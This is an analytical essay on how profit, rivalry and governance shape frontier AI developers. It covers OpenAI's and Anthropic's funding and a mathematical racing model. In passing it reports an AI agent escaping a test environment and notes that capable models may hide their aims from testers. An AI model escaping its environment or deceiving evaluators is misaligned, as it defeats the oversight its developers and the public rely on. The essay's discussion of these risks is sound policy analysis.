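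OpenAI set up its capped-profit company in March 2019. The first round raised over $100 million, and Microsoft then invested $1 billion. The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla put in $50 million, twice his largest previous initial investment, and sent his own investors a letter apologizing for how foolhardy it looked. Khosla told Fortune in March 2026 that Altman had turned to investors because "there was no other source."

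That claim is too strong if taken literally, because Tesla had offered money and some donors were willing to give. Khosla also owns a very valuable stake in OpenAI and said he had no inside knowledge of the earlier quarrels. It would be more careful to say that nobody else offered billions on terms the founders could accept. His letter of apology is better evidence for this than his statement, because if a professional risk-taker was embarrassed by a $50 million investment, a charity was unlikely to give a hundred times as much.

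Costs since then have made the point much harder to dispute. Americans gave about $590 billion to all charities in 2024, and replacing Anthropic's May 2026 funding round alone with donations would have taken 11% of that.

The best objection is that OpenAI needed the money to build frontier models, while its purpose was to make sure that AGI benefits humanity. With $240 million in cash and credits, it could have tested other companies' models, published safety research and advised governments for years. OpenAI argued in its Charter that an organisation must be at the cutting edge to be effective, and that policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. The argument that donations were too small therefore depends on this claim about influence.

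### The December 2024 argument for changing OpenAI's structure

Five years after creating the caps, OpenAI used similar reasoning to argue for removing them. It said it had estimated in 2019 that building AGI would take around $10 billion. By 2024, major companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and OpenAI again needed more money than it had imagined. Investors wanted to back it, but at that scale they needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness", meaning ordinary shares without unusual conditions.

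OpenAI therefore proposed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation that would control its own operations. The nonprofit would receive shares in exchange, become one of the best-resourced charities in history, and spend its money on health care, education and science. OpenAI also complained that the existing structure did not allow its board to directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission. The critics who wrote the two open letters saw that restriction as the structure's main virtue.

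Investors disliked the caps because they could deny them most of a large return. OpenAI (2019) limited its first investors to 100 times their money and planned lower limits for later rounds. Khosla's $50 million bought about 5% of a company valued at $1 billion. At the $852 billion valuation of mid-2026, 5% would be worth $42.6 billion, but the cap would have limited his return to $5 billion. Even if later rounds had diluted his stake by three quarters, it would be worth more than twice the cap. OpenAI's licensing plans also gave investors no claim on the profits from AGI itself, and Fortune (2024) expected OpenAI to remove that exclusion too.

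It is harder to see why they needed the nonprofit to give up control. In Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose?* (2025), an episode of a podcast he co-hosts, Zingales argued that investors could already make 100 times their money, so the nonprofit's control would cost them money only when it blocked a plan that was both very profitable and bad for humanity. Investors should not be in control in those cases.

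Zingales leaves out the possibility that the board is wrong. Suppose a safe product would earn $10 billion, and there is a one in five chance that an overcautious board blocks it. Investors would lose $2 billion on average, so they would pay less for their shares. They could therefore want control without wishing anyone harm, but the example only shows that the nonprofit's control makes capital more expensive.

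Later events support Zingales. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on AI policy, warned that a separate, rich nonprofit might leave the business free to become a "normal company", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). After months of talks with the attorneys general, OpenAI left its nonprofit in control and removed only the profit caps. Taylor said the new arrangement let the company keep advancing frontier AI, and investors continued to buy stakes in it.

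Investors had pressed OpenAI to restructure. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, had agreed to lead a $40 billion round but could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025. Through that pressure, investors gained unlimited returns but not formal control. The nonprofit kept control, although OpenAI's original plan would have taken it away.

### Needing capital and giving up control

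A company does not have to repay its shareholders by any set date. Once the managers have spent the money on chips, they could overpay themselves, issue cheap shares to their friends, or decide that their mission requires giving the product away. Investors therefore ask for protection as well as profit, such as votes, a board seat, a veto over new shares, or the right to get their money back first if someone buys the company.

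Investors in young companies also ask for very high returns, because most of those companies fail. If nine out of ten equal investments lose everything, the tenth must return ten times the amount invested in it for the investor to break even. A promised return of 8% a year would not compensate them for that risk.

Companies can sell profit and control separately, and AI companies have already done so in several ways.

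| Source of money | What the investor can earn | Formal say in decisions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares | No upper limit | Votes | Anthropic's listed shares |
| Non-voting shares | No upper limit | None on general matters | Anthropic's shares for strategic partners |
| Capped returns | Up to a fixed multiple | Whatever the contract allows | OpenAI, 2019 to 2025 |
| Bonds and loans | Agreed interest | Little, unless the company breaks the terms | Broadcom's loan offer to Anthropic |

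Bonds suit companies with steady income. A lender who sees a 30% chance of losing everything needs $143 back on every $100 to break even, so a start-up with no product cannot realistically borrow billions. Lenders also set conditions and can take over assets if the company misses a payment. Debt becomes more practical once a company has paying customers, which is one reason it would have been little help to OpenAI in 2019.

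OpenAI was at first able to raise money while capping investors' returns. Investors signed documents agreeing that the Charter came before their returns, even if they lost their entire investment. The board could also cancel all their equity if safety required it. Microsoft invested $1 billion on broadly similar terms. The caps lasted until OpenAI was raising much larger sums and competitors were offering shares without caps.

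Anthropic's listing is the clearest case of raising money without giving investors control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' special share carries 50.1% of the general vote but no right to profits, so public shareholders cannot outvote the founders. Investors still made the listing the largest on record.

So a company can need capital from investors without letting them decide. But excluding investors doesn't ensure that the people who decide have no financial stake. Anthropic's seven founders have the votes, and they also own billions of dollars' worth of ordinary shares, which give them a large share of the profit.

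Funders can also have influence without votes. When Musk stopped giving money to OpenAI in 2017, he was a donor and owned no shares, because OpenAI had none. He could still make demands because OpenAI was expecting his money to pay its staff. A company that must raise another $20 billion next year will listen to potential investors, whatever voting rights its shares carry. Raising money from many sources, or having enough in the bank to refuse an offer, may protect its independence as effectively as a special class of shares.

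### A place at the frontier

Anthropic's founders were worried about AI, yet they left OpenAI and built a competitor. They argue that powerful AI is probably coming whatever they do, so it is better for careful developers to be among those building it. In its constitution for Claude, a document about how the model should behave and why, Anthropic argues that commercial success lets it study frontier models and gives it more influence over policy and industry norms. The company adds that commercial success also brings competitive pressure, and that it must be willing to give up that success if its mission requires it.

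The research part of the argument is plausible. A model cannot hide its aims from testers until it is capable enough to recognise a test, so researchers who had only older models might never see this behaviour. The company that trains a model can also watch how its behaviour develops and change the training method, while outsiders usually get only the finished model.

Some evidence also suggests that a frontier AI company can influence the norms of its competitors. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within nine months. Anthropic's example can't fully explain this, because the British government had asked AI companies for such policies ahead of its AI summit that November.

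Governments and competitors pay attention to companies at the frontier. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Altman promptly supported it, and OpenAI revealed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Altman spoke to the UN Security Council about shared standards the same month. At the end of November Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the first stage of training its next models by at least six weeks to make them safer (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). A university professor could have written the essay, but could not have ordered the delay without running a company that trains such models.

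The most serious objection is that companies that joined the race to make it safer have sped it up. According to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), Musk backed OpenAI to offset Google's hold on the field, and told The Economist in July 2026 that founding it, and Anthropic's later split from it, had accelerated the race he wanted to slow. He is a rival of both companies, but the facts fit his account. In its December 2024 post, OpenAI took some credit for the "vibrant competition" in AI.

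A company can also become less able to use its influence as it spends more to keep it. Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company but would not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry did. He also found that its business plan depends on AI that improves AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without such AI. Anthropic's six-week delay, announced a month later, shows that it will make some sacrifice alone. But a delay that short is little evidence of what the company would do if safety required a year.

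Bethany McLean, Zingales's co-host, made a more modest version of the influence argument for OpenAI. If OpenAI shut down tomorrow, she said, others would build AGI anyway, so perhaps it should become an ordinary company and keep some say in how that happens. Their guest Rose Chan Loui, who studies nonprofit law, suggested that a truly independent nonprofit could instead take its share of the money and back whichever company it trusted most, even Anthropic. The nonprofit would have less access to unfinished models than a company that trains its own, but it could later switch its support to a different company.

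### Customers, insurers and courts

No customer asks for a less safe AI product. A bank that uses a chatbot to answer its customers loses money when the chatbot invents a fee, so it has good reason to test several models and pay more for one that makes fewer mistakes. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has argued that the market will reward safe AI for this reason, and has compared publishing a model's failures to a carmaker releasing its crash tests.

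Selling products can also teach a company about safety, because millions of users will try things that no tester thought of. OpenAI built its first product in 2020 because it needed to show investors some revenue before reaching AGI. It says it learned in the process how different safety in the real world was from what it had expected in the laboratory.

Customers pay for the kinds of safety they want, so a company can lose business by keeping restrictions they don't want, as Anthropic's prospectus shows. In February 2026 President Trump directed federal agencies, together one of the largest customers in the world, to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow every lawful use, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic warns investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection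 in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). It also warns that its views on safety may bring "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, in order to sound like a normal company. If he is right, its managers did not expect investors to admire such sacrifices.

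Commercial pressure works best on harms that are small and frequent. Suppose a model does a million jobs a year and makes an expensive mistake in one of every 1,000. Those 1,000 mistakes are enough for buyers to compare it with a rival that makes 500. Some will switch. Others will sue, and the company can afford to pay them. An insurer can estimate next year's claims from this year's and charge a careful company less.

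None of this works well for a rare catastrophe. If a careless company has a 1 in 500 chance of causing one each year, and a careful company has a 1 in 5,000 chance, the careless company still has a 98% chance of a clean record after ten years, against 99.8% for the careful one. Customers who judge by the record cannot tell them apart, and the careless company can spend less on testing and release its models earlier.

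Punishment after a catastrophe comes too late and is too small, because a court can take no more than the company is worth. Insurers would have no past claims to use in setting premiums, and many of their customers might claim at once. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

The market also does little for people who are neither customers nor shareholders. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, notes that the filing treats harms such as job losses and rogue AI agents as possible costs to Anthropic. His own register of AI risks, with 103 entries so far, starts from the people harmed, including someone in the Netherlands whom an algorithm wrongly flagged for fraud. He wants Anthropic to publish a second document about risks to the public. That would help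 outsiders see the harm, but somebody would still have to make the company pay for it.

### Competition, prices and power

OpenAI made the case for competition most recently on 30 November 2026, when Altman and Brockman wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit*, from June, had called a future with widely distributed power the safer one. Khosla invested in 2019 for a similar reason. He thought the West needed another AI effort besides Google's because he feared that China might come to dominate the technology.

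Competition has helped lower prices. In March 2023 OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-4 to read a million tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. Fourteen months later it charged $5 for GPT-4o, a faster model that was at least as good at most tasks. Better chips and software made some of this cut possible, but a company without rivals could have kept more of the saving.

The effect of competition on power is less clear. Five companies with frontier models are better than one if the danger is a single owner who can dictate terms to everyone else, which is what Brockman and Sutskever feared from Musk in 2017. But a few very rich people may control all five, and some of the companies are tied together, as Google is to Anthropic. If the danger is a model that escapes its developer's control, more developers mean more chances for an escape.

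Altman and Brockman conceded part of this in the same statement. They asked AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities, because cautious companies fall behind without shared rules. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a test environment, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

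Competition law makes such agreements difficult because it is partly meant to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back a product. Amodei asked the American government in September to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety, and some people suspected that the companies mainly wanted protection from antitrust cases. An outside referee could ease that suspicion, but Altman and Brockman did not say who would check that companies kept to the limits, or what would happen to a company that exceeded them.

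## The view that rivalry and power distort judgement more than profit

If cautious companies fall behind their rivals, as Altman and Brockman say, a cautious charity would fall behind too. Some people conclude that removing the profit motive from AI would change little, because those in charge would still fear that someone worse might build AGI first, and some of them would still want to be the one who builds it.

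Employees of AI companies often describe the pressure on them without mentioning profit. In July 2026, 1,224 of them signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support work on tools for slowing AI development. According to the text in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wrote that "each company—and country" was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. The letter thus describes the same pressure on countries, which have no shareholders. The signatories also came from companies with very different owners, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

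### A model of the race

The best-known mathematical version of this argument is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. It models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score wins.

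The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*, the safety level the winner chose, and otherwise causes a disaster. If *s* is 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%, however careful the losers were.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. The team does not mind who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

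Suppose there are two teams, *µ* and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose total safety, each has a 50% chance of winning and nothing goes wrong, so the race is worth 0.5 to each.

Now one team lowers its safety to 0.9. Its chance of winning rises to 59.5%, and its chance of winning safely is 0.595 × 0.9, or about 54%. It is better off, but it has created a risk of disaster where there was none. The other team has the same reason to cut its precautions, and then the first has a reason to cut again. They stop at 0.5, because below that level a further cut would lower a team's own chance of winning safely. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team has only a 25% chance of winning safely, which is worse for both than if neither had cut its precautions.

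Armstrong and colleagues calculate the safety level, *s*, at which teams stop cutting safety, for any number of teams, *n*. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε/µ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *s × e* to it. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the cut only adds *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s = µ/(e × n)*. If *µ* is at least as large as *e × n*, every team chooses total safety.

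With *µ* at 1, the formula gives these chances of disaster:

| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 60% |
| Enmity of 1 | 50% | 80% |

A larger *µ* makes the race safer, because differences in skill then matter more and skipping a precaution seldom changes who wins.

Information about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and *µ* at 2, there is no risk if the teams know nothing about anyone's capability. If each team knows only its own, the risk is 33%, because a team that knows it is weak will gamble. If everyone knows everything, the risk is 42%, because the leader can see when a rival is close and cuts its precautions to stay ahead. AI companies are probably nearest to this last case, since they publish their test scores and can try one another's products.

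Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With an enmity of 0.5 and *µ* at 4, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five, because the leader among five teams is less likely to be a weak team that took risks.

These percentages are no guide to the real risk from AI, because the model assumes a single winner, a single finish line, and that every precaution slows a team down. Real customers sometimes pay more for a careful product. But the model shows that teams can end up in a dangerous race even when all of them dislike disaster and none has misjudged the odds.

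The prize in this race could be scientific fame or the safety of one's country rather than money. A nonprofit that dreads its rivals has an enmity near 1 and would cut the same precautions as a company that wants their customers, while a nonprofit that did not mind who won would cut none. In these terms, OpenAI's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI first is a promise to have no enmity towards that project.

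### Fear and ambition among OpenAI's founders

OpenAI's founders feared a rival before they started the organisation. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman*, a collection of messages from Musk's lawsuit.

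A month later Altman suggested reducing conflicts of interest by giving researchers shares in Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, so that their financial gains would be "uncorrelated to what they build". That might have kept their pay from affecting their research, but they would still have been trying to beat Google.

In 2016, when nobody could own shares in OpenAI, Elon Musk wrote that Google's AI laboratory DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought its victory would be very bad because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world" philosophy, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

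By July 2017 OpenAI, a nonprofit with 55 staff, was planning to win a race. Sutskever wrote that to build safe AGI, OpenAI had to produce the best AI results every year and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage".

Two months later he and Brockman sent Musk the email warning of an "AGI dictatorship". They agreed with Musk that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create one, but by then they were also worried about Musk. He had told them he hated being a chief executive but needed the job so that everyone would know who was in charge. According to OpenAI, he also said he did not care about owning shares for himself and only needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. In the same email they asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and whether AGI was really his main motivation.

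The messages from 2015 and 2016 are the best evidence for this view because they predate the founders' negotiations over shares. They show that fear of a rival shaped OpenAI's plans while it was a nonprofit. They don't show that anyone skipped a safety test, though OpenAI had little at the time that could have hurt anybody.

Brockman also saw the danger of racing. In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI should take a "better red than dead" view, borrowing a Cold War slogan for people who preferred communist rule to nuclear war, and should not be willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". This amounts to an enmity below 1, where a rival's victory is still better than disaster.

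### Anthropic's condition for slowing down

Anthropic now argues that most of any slowdown has to be coordinated. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that in February 2026 the company removed a commitment to pause under certain conditions from its Responsible Scaling Policy and recast some other safeguards as "industry-wide recommendations". In June it wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development (Buntz, 2026, *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development*).

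Its chief executive set out the conditions in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

1. Companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

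Anthropic committed to taking only the first step alone. Mowshowitz found the same position in the company's October prospectus. Anthropic also tells investors there that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Nolan reported. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has likewise argued that AI companies cannot deal with the risks alone, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control*.

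The racing model gives this position some support. Suppose one of the two teams that ended up at a safety level of 0.5 returns to total safety alone. Its chance of winning falls from 50% to 12.5%, but the chance of disaster falls only from 50% to 44%, because the other team now usually wins. If both teams return to total safety, the chance of disaster falls to zero.

But a company can also use a condition like this as an excuse not to slow down. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* argues that a pledge to slow down only if every rival verifiably does so "never has to be kept", because at least one rival never will. Amodei also promises that coordinated pacing would give companies more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so Anthropic would keep its place at or near the front. A company would want such an agreement whether it feared only its rivals or feared only for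 its revenue.

The staff letter is hard to interpret for the same reason. By the evening of 28 July, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed it, against 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI division, according to a count based on LinkedIn staff numbers. Anthropic's employees held shares worth enormous sums, so a large stake does not prevent people from supporting a slowdown in principle. But they were asking for tools that everyone might use later, so they gave up nothing at the time.

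In November Amodei went a little further and proposed laws including speed limits on AI that improves AI. He still called stopping or pausing development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he concedes a familiar objection to Anthropic's strategy, that a company at the front also speeds up the field.

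### What overseers without shares get wrong

An overseer with no financial stake can believe as firmly as any investor that the AI race must be won. Anthropic maintains that democracies "must lead in AI development and deployment". A trustee on a fixed fee could share that view and approve a hurried training run because of it. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises Amodei on similar grounds, treating his fear of the Chinese Communist Party as part of the reason he wants his company to help the United States.

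Excluding shareholders might even make ideology more common on boards. People who accept a demanding post for modest pay probably care about the organisation's cause more than most people do, and some of them will be too committed to it to change their minds.

Status and loyalty can also keep people quiet. Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they had held back their worries about his control because they were afraid of "having you think less of us, or losing you as partners". They said they wanted to work with him so much that they would give up their shares and make themselves easy to fire. They had been ready to ignore the question of who would control AGI, while Altman did not give way. A director who admires a founder may stay quiet for the same reasons, even with no financial stake. Loyalty does not always stop people from acting, since OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023.

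Unlike a shareholder, a trustee on a fixed fee also loses no money by approving a bad product. The trustee earns no more for reading a 300-page safety report than for skimming it, and so may accept whatever the executives recommend.

Most of these faults are just as common among people with shares. An executive worth $20 billion can also fear China or admire a founder. So these faults count against disinterested overseers only where removing the shares makes them worse. That is plausible for the missing financial penalty and perhaps for ideology, but there is little reason to think it is true of loyalty. Shares also provide a poor penalty, because an owner bears only a small part of the harm from a disaster.

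### How profit feeds the race

People who blame profit can accept nearly all of this and reply that money makes the race much worse. Karpf (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026) describes a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' cash, and points out that Amodei's company is winning. Amodei agrees that commercial incentives can encourage a race to the bottom. Felstead (*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025) argues that companies could reduce hostility by testing one another's models and sharing accident reports, but that fear of antitrust cases may deter them.

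In the racing model, profit can do harm in two ways. Investors pay for more teams, which raises *n*, the number of teams. They can also raise *e*, the enmity between teams. Shareholders can lose only their shares, so a rival that took the whole market would cost them about as much money as a disaster would. For someone who cared only about the shares, *e* would be close to 1.

The two effects multiply. In the table above, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 choose total safety. Raising the enmity to 1 cuts safety to 0.5, and going from two teams to five cuts it to 0.4. Doing both cuts it to 0.2, which is 0.5 times 0.4.

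OpenAI's history fits this reply well. Fear of Google led its founders to start a nonprofit, but a nonprofit with 600 graphics chips could not get far in a race. Fear then helped to bring in investment. In July 2017 Musk forwarded an article about China's AI plans and called it "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman replied with his plan for a for-profit company. Investors later financed Anthropic and xAI as well, which gave each company more rivals to worry about.

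Money also makes the race harder to stop. Around 40% of the American stock market was tied to expectations about AI by July 2026, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Many people who have never worked at an AI company would therefore lose money in a slowdown.

Governments can fund a race too. In the same article, Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher, compared AI with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. The Manhattan Project had no investors. It began largely because scientists feared that Germany would get the bomb first, and it continued after Germany surrendered.

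### How to tell rivalry from profit

Comparing commercial developers with state or nonprofit ones would test this view, but nobody can do so yet because no state or nonprofit laboratory appears to be training frontier models without commercial investors. If profit is the main problem, a government laboratory should test its models for longer than a company does and stop sooner after an accident, whereas if rivalry is, the two should behave much alike. A fair comparison would need laboratories with similar models and similar rivals, since a nonprofit with old chips may seem cautious only because it is behind.

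A company's behaviour when it is well ahead would also help show whether rivalry or profit drives it. When all the teams in the model know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by its enmity. With an enmity of 1, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the safety level from 0.2 to 0.8. A company that fears only its rivals should therefore become more careful as its lead grows. A company that cares mainly about revenue has less reason to, because every month of delay still costs it sales.

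An agreement that bound every developer would make it easiest to tell the two motives apart, because it would remove the fear of falling behind while still making investors wait longer for their returns. If companies then supported strict limits, rivalry had probably stopped them from doing so before, but if they lobbied to weaken the limits, profit would be the more likely explanation. Amodei's proposed speed limits could provide such a test, though only among American companies unless China also accepted them.

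## The case for moving decisions outside the companies

An agreement binding every developer would need somebody outside the companies to write it and check compliance. Some people would go further and take the most dangerous decisions away from the companies. When OpenAI scrapped its model Astra 6.1 in September 2026, Jasper Jackson wrote in the newsletter Transformer that this looked like a good decision, but that OpenAI should not have been the one to make it.

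People who think this way expect little from a better board, even one whose directors own no shares. The directors would still depend on the company for nearly all their information, and outsiders might not notice if they failed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Most of the policies used phrases like "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final decision or a veto. The scores measure what the companies wrote down, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly.

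On this view, one remedy is for governments or nonprofits to build the most powerful AI themselves, and another is for companies to keep building it while outsiders check their work.

### A CERN for AI

CERN is a particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments have funded jointly since 1954, because none of them wanted to bear the cost of its machines alone. A "CERN for AI" would fund computing in the same way. In 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised a European AI research council along these lines. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped to invent deep learning, has a larger project in mind. According to CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI safety*, he would develop safe AI "like a Manhattan project", but to serve the whole world and not for war or domination.

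The name covers very different plans. In the modest version, a public laboratory works alongside the companies, gives university researchers machines they could not otherwise afford, and publishes what it learns about safety. In the ambitious version, the laboratory replaces the companies at the frontier. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed this in 2023 with their Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only body allowed to build the most advanced AI.

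A public laboratory that tried to reach AGI alongside the companies could make the race worse. In Armstrong and colleagues' racing model, going from two equally hostile teams to three raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%. A public laboratory might be less hostile than a company, but its rivals would still have one more competitor to worry about. If the laboratory were the only one allowed to build AGI, the race would end, provided that America and China both enforced the ban on everyone else. But governments that could agree on that ban could probably also agree on speed limits for companies, a much less drastic step.

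CERN is also an awkward model for work on dangerous technology. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. Publishing the full design of an AGI would let others build one, a danger that research on the Higgs boson doesn't pose. A public AI laboratory would therefore have to keep secrets, and outsiders would have as much trouble checking on it as they have checking on OpenAI.

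Governments have tried to share control of a dangerous technology before. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic weapons under an international authority. The Soviet Union wanted the American bombs destroyed before it accepted controls, but the United States wanted the controls first, and the plan soon failed. Bengio described this episode in an open letter in October 2026 and blamed "a race that neither side would step out of first".

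### LawZero and the call to leave

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in 2025. It is trying to build a system that predicts what is true, including how likely an action is to do harm, whereas AI companies mostly build agents, which pursue goals. Such a predictor could check an agent's actions before they happen. If the agent was about to run a command that had a 3% chance of deleting a hospital's records, and the limit was 0.1%, the predictor would block it.

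Bengio now argues that the predictor can itself become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. Critics doubt that the design would be that reliable in practice. They also fear that it will arrive too late, because frontier models are improving quickly and are expensive to match. Bengio has said that a system guarding an agent must be at least as smart as the agent, so LawZero will eventually have to bear that cost.

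Bengio's (2026) October letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, was partly a recruitment notice, addressed to the researchers he had trained and those who had trained on his work. He argued that safety teams were not slowing the race enough, and that their work sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He wrote that shareholders, profit and the race itself placed real constraints on chief executives. He rejected the usual reasons for carrying on, including the fear that China would get there first and each American company's belief that it alone would behave morally. He wrote that LawZero answered to no shareholders, but that it lacked time and people.

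Bengio also admitted in the letter that for years he had engaged in motivated reasoning about the dangers of AI, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could keep doing work he loved. He was a university professor for most of that time, and he does not mention money. LawZero's researchers could love their work just as much, so leaving a company and giving up its shares would not free them from this kind of bias.

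Bengio granted that employees have real reasons to stay, above all their access to information and resources. Someone who resigns gives that up, and the company can hire a replacement who worries less. If only a few people resign, they may just speed up the drift towards less cautious staff. A company would slow down only if a large group with hard-to-replace skills left together.

On the other hand, people are good at finding reasons to stay in a job that is making them rich. Bengio quoted Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September and described an atmosphere of "almost resignation" among colleagues. By Coxon's account, they had accepted that the race was happening and focused on doing their own part safely. That could describe people who thought hard and decided to stay or people who stopped asking whether they should, and employees with unvested shares may have trouble telling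 which they are.

### Public budgets beside one company's bill

Bengio wrote that Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to LawZero. That is a large sum for a nonprofit, but Anthropic must pay $70.7 billion for compute and other commitments in the year from the end of September 2026, an average of $194 million a day.

The European Union has more money to spend. It plans to build seven "gigafactories", large computing centres for AI, at a cost of about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's report of von der Leyen's remarks at a November summit. In 2021 the American government gave $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone, according to *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025), a review essay on AI and international law.

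| Public money | Amount | How long it would cover Anthropic's payments |
|---|---|---|
| Canada and Germany's commitment to LawZero | Over $200 million | One day |
| American academic AI research in 2021 | $1.5 billion | Eight days |
| The EU's seven gigafactories | €30 billion, or roughly $35 billion | Six months |

The gap is wider over the longer term. The gigafactories would cost about 4% of the $895 billion that Anthropic has committed over some two decades. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, has put its compute deals at $500 billion, and the gigafactories would cost only 7% of even that smaller figure. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Calvin's figure along with Amodei's reply that the deals are ordinary business.

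The table makes the public side look weaker than it is, because Anthropic uses much of its compute to serve paying customers. A laboratory without customers would not need that compute. If a third of the $70.7 billion went to research and training, the gigafactory money would last about eighteen months instead of six.

The gigafactories, however, will rent or lend computing power to many companies and researchers across several countries rather than operate as a laboratory, and the EU expects private investors to share the cost. They change who owns some of the machines, but their users will still decide what to train on them. A government could reserve one for safety research, which might be the most useful way to use it.

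A public project would find it harder to hire staff than to buy chips. Chesterman notes that about 20% of people with a new doctorate in AI went into industry two decades ago, and about 70% do now. Giving five people $44 million each, the average Anthropic employee's paper wealth, would use up LawZero's government funding. A public project would have to recruit people willing to earn far less, as LawZero does.

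On present budgets, a public project could train models some way behind the frontier, test other developers' models and do research that does not need the largest machines, but it could not keep pace with even one leading company. The limit is political rather than economic, because the American government spends about $7 trillion a year and could match Anthropic's bill with about 1% of its budget if Congress wanted to.

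### Governments have their own motives

A government laboratory would still answer to people with something to gain. Generals may want AI for weapons, and a president may want good economic news before an election. Anthropic was able to refuse to let the American government use its models for mass domestic surveillance, but nobody at a government-owned laboratory could have refused for long.

Governments can also have a financial interest. They collect taxes on AI profits, and their voters' pensions hold AI shares. A finance minister who needs the tax revenue may view a proposed delay much as an investor does.

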